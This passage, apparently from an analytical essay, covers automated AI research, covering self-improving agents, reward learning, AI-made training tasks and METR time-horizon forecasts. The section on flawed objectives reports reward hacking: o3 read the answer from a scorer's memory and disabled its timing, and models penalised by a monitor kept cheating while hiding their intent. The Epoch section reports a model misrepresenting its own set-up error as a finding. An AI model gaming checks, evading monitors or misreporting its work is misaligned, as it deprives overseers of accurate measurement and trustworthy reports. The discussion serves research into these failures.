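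*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a single coding agent and builds an archive of variants. In each round, an agent from the archive adds a suggested feature to its own code, and the resulting agent takes a coding test and joins the archive. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the share of problems solved on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), which reports that figure, also lists the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which went from 17% to 53% on a different part of SWE-bench. Later systems have scored as high as 78.3%, but they used other models, so their higher scores don't show how much better agents have become at rewriting their own code.

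*Darwin Godel Machine* treats these gains as evidence of recursive improvement, on the grounds that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because fixing a known bug and thinking of a useful new tool are different skills. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This would be unnecessary if an agent's own coding score reliably predicted how well it improves itself.

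These systems also keep the language model's weights frozen, and in the *Darwin Godel Machine* experiments the agents could not edit the procedure that maintains the archive. The software can only bring out abilities that the model already has. Prime Intellect's runs give a rough idea of how much the software matters compared with the model. The same model, Kimi K3, closed 52.2% of the gap with one company's agent software and 45.8% with another's, whereas the models as a group ranged from 8% to 82%. The two Kimi runs also differed in length, so the software may not account for all of the six-point difference.

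### From small runs to large ones

Almost all these searches use small models because a search takes hundreds or thousands of trials. Developers care about the large model, though, and an improvement found on a small one may not carry over. For example, under the K2 Team's rule, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so an agent that copied the best rate from a small model to one 100 times larger would set it ten times too high.

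AlphaEvolve's engineering gains mostly avoid the problem. Novikov and colleagues measured the new kernel rule on real chips, with matrix sizes that Google's engineers were using. The rule changes how the chip divides up the arithmetic without changing the answer. By contrast, a new optimiser or network design changes what the model learns, so the only certain test is to train the large model with it.

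Some evidence suggests that such changes can still help in larger models. Karpathy's 20 improvements carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, though both are tiny by current standards. The jump in scale was much larger for Muon, an optimiser that a human contestant invented for the NanoGPT speedrun on a model with 124 million weights. Muon later helped to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, although Kimi K2's developers had to add a safeguard to keep training stable at that size. So a discovery from a small experiment can matter at the frontier, but somebody has to pick it out from the many that don't and then adapt it.

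*RSI-Opt* (2026) tested whether automated discoveries generalise. Its agents inspect a training run and revise the optimiser's code while the model is still training. Between runs, the system updates the agents' instructions, a playbook of lessons and a library of code. The system learned from three tasks and was tested on six others. The agents improved on the three training tasks with all three language models tested. On the unseen machine-learning tasks, however, the benefit peaked early, and further rounds increasingly fitted the playbook to the training tasks. Automated search overfits in the same way as ordinary training, so running it for longer can make its discoveries less useful on other tasks.

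A hidden test helps prevent overfitting, but trying ideas on large models still takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that rewrite their own code get feedback with little compute, whereas measuring a single proposal for improving a language model takes a full training run. The system it describes therefore trains a second model to predict how much a proposal would help, and uses a small number of real runs to keep the predictions accurate. The search then needs fewer training runs, but the predictions are likely to be least reliable for the unusual ideas that would be most valuable.

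The alternative is to let agents use the compute themselves. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Google hasn't disclosed how much they control.

### What people still supply

In the searches of 2017, the main human contribution was choosing a good search space. With program search, it has shifted largely to designing the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can change almost any code the user marks, but it keeps whatever scores well, so a carelessly designed evaluator leads to bad programs. Designing a good one can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper about how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it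 towards valid solutions. They often couldn't say what they wanted until they had seen the system produce something else.

People also supply judgement during long projects. Yang (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that the American laboratory Mirendil, starting from an empty repository, pre-trained a language model for code in three and a half months with one researcher, a team of agents and less than $10 million of compute. The agents did over 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging, while the researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at key moments. On seven code collections that the model hadn't trained on, its average score was second only to Kimi K3 among the models compared.

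That 99% is a share of the work, and it is weak evidence of how the project would have gone without the researcher. Agents working alone still do poorly against experts. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 29 tasks from the daily work of a language-model laboratory, ranging from pre-training a model to serving a finished assistant. The best agent, which ran on Fable 5.2, reached the standard of a human expert in 3.4% of its attempts.

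## Automating the objective and the choice of problem

Every automated search described so far needed a score, and people supplied it. Automating the choice of score is harder, because a search for a better score needs some way to compare scores, and that is yet another score. Suppose $R$ is the objective, $w^*(R)$ is the model that training on $R$ produces, and $U$ measures how good that model really is for the developers' purposes. Choosing the objective well means solving

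$$\max_R \; U(w^*(R)), \quad \text{where } w^*(R) = \arg\max_w R(w)$$

The optimisation method handles the inner problem of finding the weights. The outer problem requires $U$, which usually exists only as the developers' opinion once they see the results. If they could write $U$ as a program that takes little compute to run, they could often train on it directly and would not need $R$.

Exceptions occur when a program can recognise success, but success is too rare at first for a system to learn from it. A random policy for a robot hand will almost never spin a pen, so a reward for spinning the pen provides almost no training signal. One can then search for a more helpful $R$, because $U$ is available to judge it. Automation of the objective has gone furthest in cases like this. Elsewhere, developers have mostly tried to approximate $U$.

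### Learning a score from human choices

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a score learned from people. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score $r$ such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

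Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for $A$ predicts that people will choose $A$ about 88% of the time. The robot then trained with $r$ as its reward. One robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in a formula, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

Developers use the same method for language models, with pairs of answers instead of clips. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion weights this way, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but lacked this training.

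The method automates the application of human judgement by turning an hour of people's choices between clips into a scoring function that a training run can use millions of times. But the judgement, including its mistakes, still comes from people. In the 2017 work, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people comparing clips.

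### AI feedback and AI-written rewards

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human choices with a model's. Their method, constitutional AI, uses a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, rewrites it, and later trains on the rewritten version. A model then judges which of two answers is more harmless according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model. People still judge which answers are more helpful.

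For harmlessness, people now supplied about a page of text instead of a large collection of comparisons. AI judges have since become routine. Weston and Foerster describe them, along with synthetic data, as standard building blocks of frontier models, but list the reliability of a model's judgements of its own work as an open problem. An AI judge helps only if it can recognise better answers than the model currently gives. This is plausible for many tasks, since spotting an error in a proof is often easier than writing the proof. It is much less obvious for tasks like judging whether a research direction will matter in two years.

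Language models can also write the reward as a program. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 reads the code of a robot simulator and proposes reward functions. For the pen, a proposal might add points for the right angle and subtract some for dropping it. Eureka trains a robot with each proposal, measures how well the robot does the task, and gives GPT-4 the results to help it write better reward functions. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

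This does automate the choice of $R$, but it worked because people had provided $U$, a measure of success for each task. GPT-4 was finding a better way to teach a skill that people had already defined. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can take over the engineering of objectives, but it provides little evidence about who decides what those objectives are for.

### Training tasks made by AI

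Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks with reliable scores, and since 2025 developers have increasingly used AI to produce them. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, describes one procedure for doing so:

1. People specify a category of task, such as planning a trip.
2. An agent collects relevant data, for instance on hotels and trains, and stores it in a database.
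3. The agent writes tools for querying the database.
4. It writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution may use only the tools, so it can't read the answer straight from the database.
5. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one or the other until they agree.
6. It makes the task harder and repeats the last two steps.

DeepSeek then discarded tasks that its model failed in all of a hundred attempts, which left 1,827 environments. The procedure aims for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Planning a trip that satisfies a dozen constraints may take a long search, but a program can verify each constraint immediately.

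*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, which Weston and Foerster list as an example of this approach, goes further by training the model to set good tasks. One model plays both roles. As the proposer, it writes small programming puzzles, and as the solver, it tries to answer them. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

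The reward is zero for a puzzle that is impossible or that the solver always gets right, and 0.75 for one it gets right a quarter of the time. Running the code determines the correct answer, so no person needs to supply it.

However, the formula rewards difficulty, which is a poor guide to value. A pointlessly convoluted program could score as high as one that helps a model learn a useful technique. Weston and Foerster list the quality, correctness and diversity of such tasks as open problems, along with whether models can apply what they learn from them elsewhere. People currently answer these questions by training a model on the tasks and evaluating it with tests they trust.

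### How optimisation exploits a flawed objective

All these methods produce a score that only approximates what developers want. An optimiser selects whatever raises the score, so it will find solutions that score well but aren't what developers want, if its search can reach them. AI safety researchers call this reward hacking.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on a test in which it asked OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a kernel, the same sort of job that AlphaEvolve did at Google. The scoring program checked the kernel's output against the correct answer and timed it. In one run, o3's code found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. The kernel got an excellent score without doing the calculation. About 30% of o3's runs on METR's set of AI research tasks, where it could often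 read the scoring code, involved reward hacking, compared with less than 1% on a broader set of software tasks.

More optimisation makes this worse. Suppose that an honest proposal makes the kernel between 1 and 1.5 times as fast, with every value in that range equally likely, and that one proposal in a thousand is a hack that makes it no faster but registers as a fifty-fold improvement. The search tries $n$ proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. It picks a hack whenever it has found one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

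| Proposals tried | Chance that the winner is a hack | Average measured speed-up | Average real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.94 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 10% | 6.11 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32.2 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0 | 1.00 |

A short search helps because it finds better legitimate proposals. Searching longer adds almost no further legitimate gains, while the chance of a hack keeps growing. The score improves at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would think the longest search had gone best. A more capable model could make this worse by proposing hacks more often than once in a thousand proposals.

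Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same pattern with reward models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the smaller ones. When they generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the true score followed

$$U(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

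Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally produce, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and then declines, although the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, moved the peak to a larger $d$. Better objectives therefore permit more optimisation, but each has a limit, and finding it requires an independent way to measure $U$.

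Developers can fix a hack once they notice it. For example, they could have run the kernel scorer in a separate process. Adding an AI monitor to the score can teach the model to hide its cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Because the monitor had become part of $R$, training rewarded the model for evading it. The researchers suggested keeping such monitors out of training. This keeps the monitor independent, but someone then has to read its reports and decide what to change.

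### Judging what is worth doing

Choosing a problem is harder to automate than specifying an objective. A developer can test an objective by training on it and checking whether the result is what they wanted. Choosing a problem means deciding which purpose to pursue, and developers may not learn whether they chose well for years, if ever, because nobody finds out how the rejected projects would have gone.

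One way to score a research idea is to ask experts to rate it. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested whether such ratings predict how good the finished project will be. In their 2024 study, researchers in language processing judged ideas from an AI system to be more novel than ideas from human experts. The team then recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. In the 2025 results, the AI's ideas lost much more of their score than the human ideas did once reviewers saw the finished projects, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The language model behind those ideas is now old, and a current one might do better. The problem with the method remains, because training a model to please reviewers of proposals would have rewarded the ideas that later disappointed.

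Newer models have shown related weaknesses. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which information to prioritise and which measures of success to focus on, the latter being a small-scale version of choosing an objective.

METR tested judgement more directly in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its capability update of 20 November 2026. The update also revises METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete. In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. This task is close to the hard part of AI research, because whoever designs an evaluation decides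 what is worth measuring and what counts as success.

METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI's designs useful. These results can both be true if a design can narrowly pass the bar without being one that METR would spend money running.

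In another of METR's tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few tests of this kind, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch AI's employees. They gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. They listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and scored each model by the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

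In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so this score doesn't mean AI was two-thirds of the way to automating the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

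Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 was given many graphics in Epoch AI's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round met the standard for employees, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

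The failure of the index's leaders shows the risk of forecasting research automation from benchmarks alone. Most benchmarks use questions with clear answers, and the best available model on those questions can still fall short on less well-defined work.

However, the task list is biased in a way that makes AI look worse over time. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as automation advances.

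### Systems that go from idea to paper

If AI could choose its own problems well, it could in principle run a research project without help. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an early system of this kind in 2024, called The AI Scientist. It works through a fixed sequence:

1. A language model proposes ideas, using a small program that people have supplied as a starting point, and searches the literature to see whether they are new.
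2. A coding agent changes the program and runs the experiments.
3. The language model writes a paper about the results.
4. An AI reviewer grades the paper, and the grade can inform later ideas.

Each paper cost about $15 to produce. An outside evaluation by Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) found that 5 of the 12 experiments the system attempted failed because of coding errors, and that it labelled well-known techniques as new. A second version, in 2025, no longer needed a starting program for each topic. Sakana submitted three papers by this version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored well enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed.

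This was a modest milestone. People had picked the three papers from a larger number, workshops accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. The final grade also measures whether a paper *looks* acceptable to reviewers, which is another approximation to $U$. Jakob Foerster, who helped build the first version, and Weston argue that such systems speed up the production of papers when the goal should be better research.

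The models behind these systems are much better now, so their early failures are a poor guide to what is currently possible. But METR concluded from its June evaluation that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that the early answer from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of that question, is "No".

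### Is research judgement on a slower trend or a later one?

There are two main explanations for why AI does worse at judgement than at coding, and they lead to quite different forecasts.

On one account, judgement lags because feedback on it is slow and scarce. A thousand computers running a one-minute kernel test can produce well over a million results in a day. A research group that pursues ten directions for a year gets ten results, and can't be sure whether the idea or the execution explains each outcome. If AI improves mainly where it can practise, the gap between its judgement and its more easily tested skills should keep widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support, because the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement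 learning. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with less checkable answers.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the measurements themselves are misleading. He argues that tests tend to use clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, so they miss much of what makes real work messy.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slower, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

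METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and on that trend a two-year delay amounts to a factor of about 100. Todd's view therefore predicts a large gap today, so measuring the gap once can't settle the question. Testing the view requires measuring judgement over time to see whether the delay, in years, stays the same or grows.

Todd's best evidence of this kind comes from LMCA, the nonprofit Redwood Research's collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. METR (2026) also used it in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Models have improved steadily on LMCA for three years, and Todd extrapolates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a benchmark of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to improve some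 outcome, such as performance after fine-tuning, and scores higher if it does so with less compute. Progress on this benchmark accelerated around the start of 2026.

These results, along with the improvement in METR's evaluation-design test, are good evidence that AI judgement is improving. But neither benchmark tests the hardest part. LMCA measures agreement with experts about existing arguments. The taste benchmark fixes the outcome in advance, so it tests the choice of experiments but not the choice of problem. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. The evidence therefore favours continued progress in judgement, but it is too thin to show that judgement follows the same curve as coding with a fixed delay.

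Todd also argues that more efficient learning algorithms would let AI learn judgement from much less feedback. He thinks finding such algorithms is probably a checkable task, so AI might manage it in as little as a year. Developers could certainly set up the search by taking mathematics problems, hiding most of the answers during training, and seeing which algorithm learns most from the few that remain. It is much less certain that the best algorithm on this test would also learn to pick good research directions, because checking that would take the same slow, scarce feedback that makes research judgement hard to learn.

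## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work shows what AI can do now, but it doesn't yet provide a trend to extrapolate. Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, thought no other benchmark was better for extrapolating to very capable AI.

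### Timing people and machines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The first set had 170. One asks which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), another involves fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and a third is to make a trading tool run thirty times faster (eight hours).
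2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task.
3. Run the AI on each task about eight times.
4. Fit a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and read off the point where it crosses 50%.

If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

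Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 78% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

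A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

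### From two seconds to 27 hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals where METR calculated them for that model. Most of the estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that enlarged the task set to 228 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
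|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks.

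Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and at 89 days for models released since 2024. The November 2026 estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

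Part of that acceleration comes from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, so the change alone made progress look about 20% faster. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Comparing only the endpoints gives a crude check on the latest figure. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 27 hours took 4.75 doublings in about 21 months, or a little over four months per doubling. The tasks at the two ends differ, so this isn't a competing estimate. Still, I would be surprised only by a doubling time well above that, and nothing here suggests a return to seven months.

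The growth rate is also more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for every model and barely changes the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts, which made up nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 data. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

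### A month of work

If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $D$ months, the wait until it reaches a task of length $L$ is

$$D \log_2 \frac{L}{h}$$

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, 167 hours, as their target partly because Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. They also chose it because new employees start to be useful after about a month.

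A month of work (167 hours) is $\log_2(167/27) \approx 2.6$ doublings from 27 hours. Those doublings take about 9 months at the latest rate, until around September 2027, or 18 months at the old rate, until about the end of May 2028. The central estimate in 2025 was mid-2029, though Kwa and colleagues noted that extrapolating the 2024–2025 trend alone gave 2027 or even late 2026.

The date depends heavily on the success rate required. In the 2025 data, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The next table assumes a factor of five, which puts today's 80% horizon at 5.4 hours.

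| Task | Reliability | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 50% | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| A week | 80% | 2.9 | 10 months | 20 months |
| A month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A month | 80% | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| A year | 80% | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

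Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast about as much as requiring tasks five times longer. If the true starting horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks only about four months later, assuming the most recent growth rate.

Higher reliability is harder to extrapolate because the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far from the data. Under the same logistic curve, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about eight minutes. AI would reach 99% reliability on month-long tasks in three years at the fast rate and six at the slow one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

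*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's length:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under the half-life curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so models reach moderate reliability sooner than under the logistic curve. But their chance of completing very long tasks is much lower. Today's best models have a 1.4% chance of completing a month-long task under the half-life curve, compared with about 17% under the logistic curve. The two curves are constructed to agree at 27 hours, so results on tasks of about that length can't show which is more accurate.

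The 50% and 80% trends may also have begun to separate in early 2026. Until then they had grown at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, pointed out that Opus 4.6 appeared to be well above the existing trend at 50% but was on it at 80%. Measurement noise is a plausible explanation, because a 50% horizon of 12 hours depends on the few tasks of that length, while an 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has more.

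### A newcomer's month

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with complete instructions, are scored by a program, and rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after allowing for length, but their scores rose about as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones. This is the best reply to the objection that the trend may not apply to real work. If messiness only lowers performance at any given time, it delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. However, a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, and METR later found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

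The time a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. METR gave some of its own software repairs to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer 27 hours. If the same ratio held for today's tasks, someone who knew the project well would need only 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

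Naam argues that the gap with real work is even larger. He estimated 80% horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with data on how models perform inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Critics objected that the index may be the wrong starting point for this comparison, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

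A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by 18 months at the latest rate. The ratio between newcomers and maintainers could explain much of it. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but if the gap is growing, the growth rate on METR's tasks is the wrong one to extrapolate for research.

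### Running out of long tasks

The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding harder tasks solves the problem for a while, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours. As AI gets closer to completing month-long tasks, forecasters therefore have to rely more on estimated task lengths rather than measured times.

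Cheating can also distort the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases detected by an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning. METR now searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each flagged run before rescoring it. The January revision also fixed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. Undetected cheating makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting every cheating run as a failure could make it too short, since the model might have solved the task without cheating.

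### Is the growth exponential?

METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential in its early part, so the data couldn't rule one out and showed only that growth hadn't started to slow.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept the exponential growth but question what it means. They re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,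 although both are tenfold increases.

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the leading models crossed that flat stretch, so some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may come from an easy part of the scale. The objection applies less to growth since early 2025, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost linearly for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that we can't say AI ability itself grows exponentially without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature, and that no measure of AI has this property. That seems right, but we can forecast when AI will finish month-long tasks without such a scale if the length of tasks it can complete keeps doubling. Whether it does depends on what has been driving the growth.

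*METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster growth since 2024 to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. That expansion can't continue for long once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, so the post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to seven-month doublings. The November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown, although a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show a change in the last few months. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend and the automation of AI research to speed it up, and a straight extrapolation leaves out both effects.

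### Experts against agents

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, compares AI with experts more directly. It has seven research engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel or predicting the best settings for a large model from small experiments. Each problem begins with a working but poor solution, and the score measures how much the person or AI improves it. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

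With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested code much faster than the experts but gained less from additional time.

That advantage has largely gone. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench. Eight-hour problems with a clear score are no longer very useful for finding where the best models fall short.

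Beating an expert who has a day to work on an unfamiliar problem is still a fairly low bar for research. The human record in the NanoGPT speedrun, which none of Prime Intellect's autonomous runs passed, includes almost two years of improvements by many contestants.

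## How automated tasks add up to faster research

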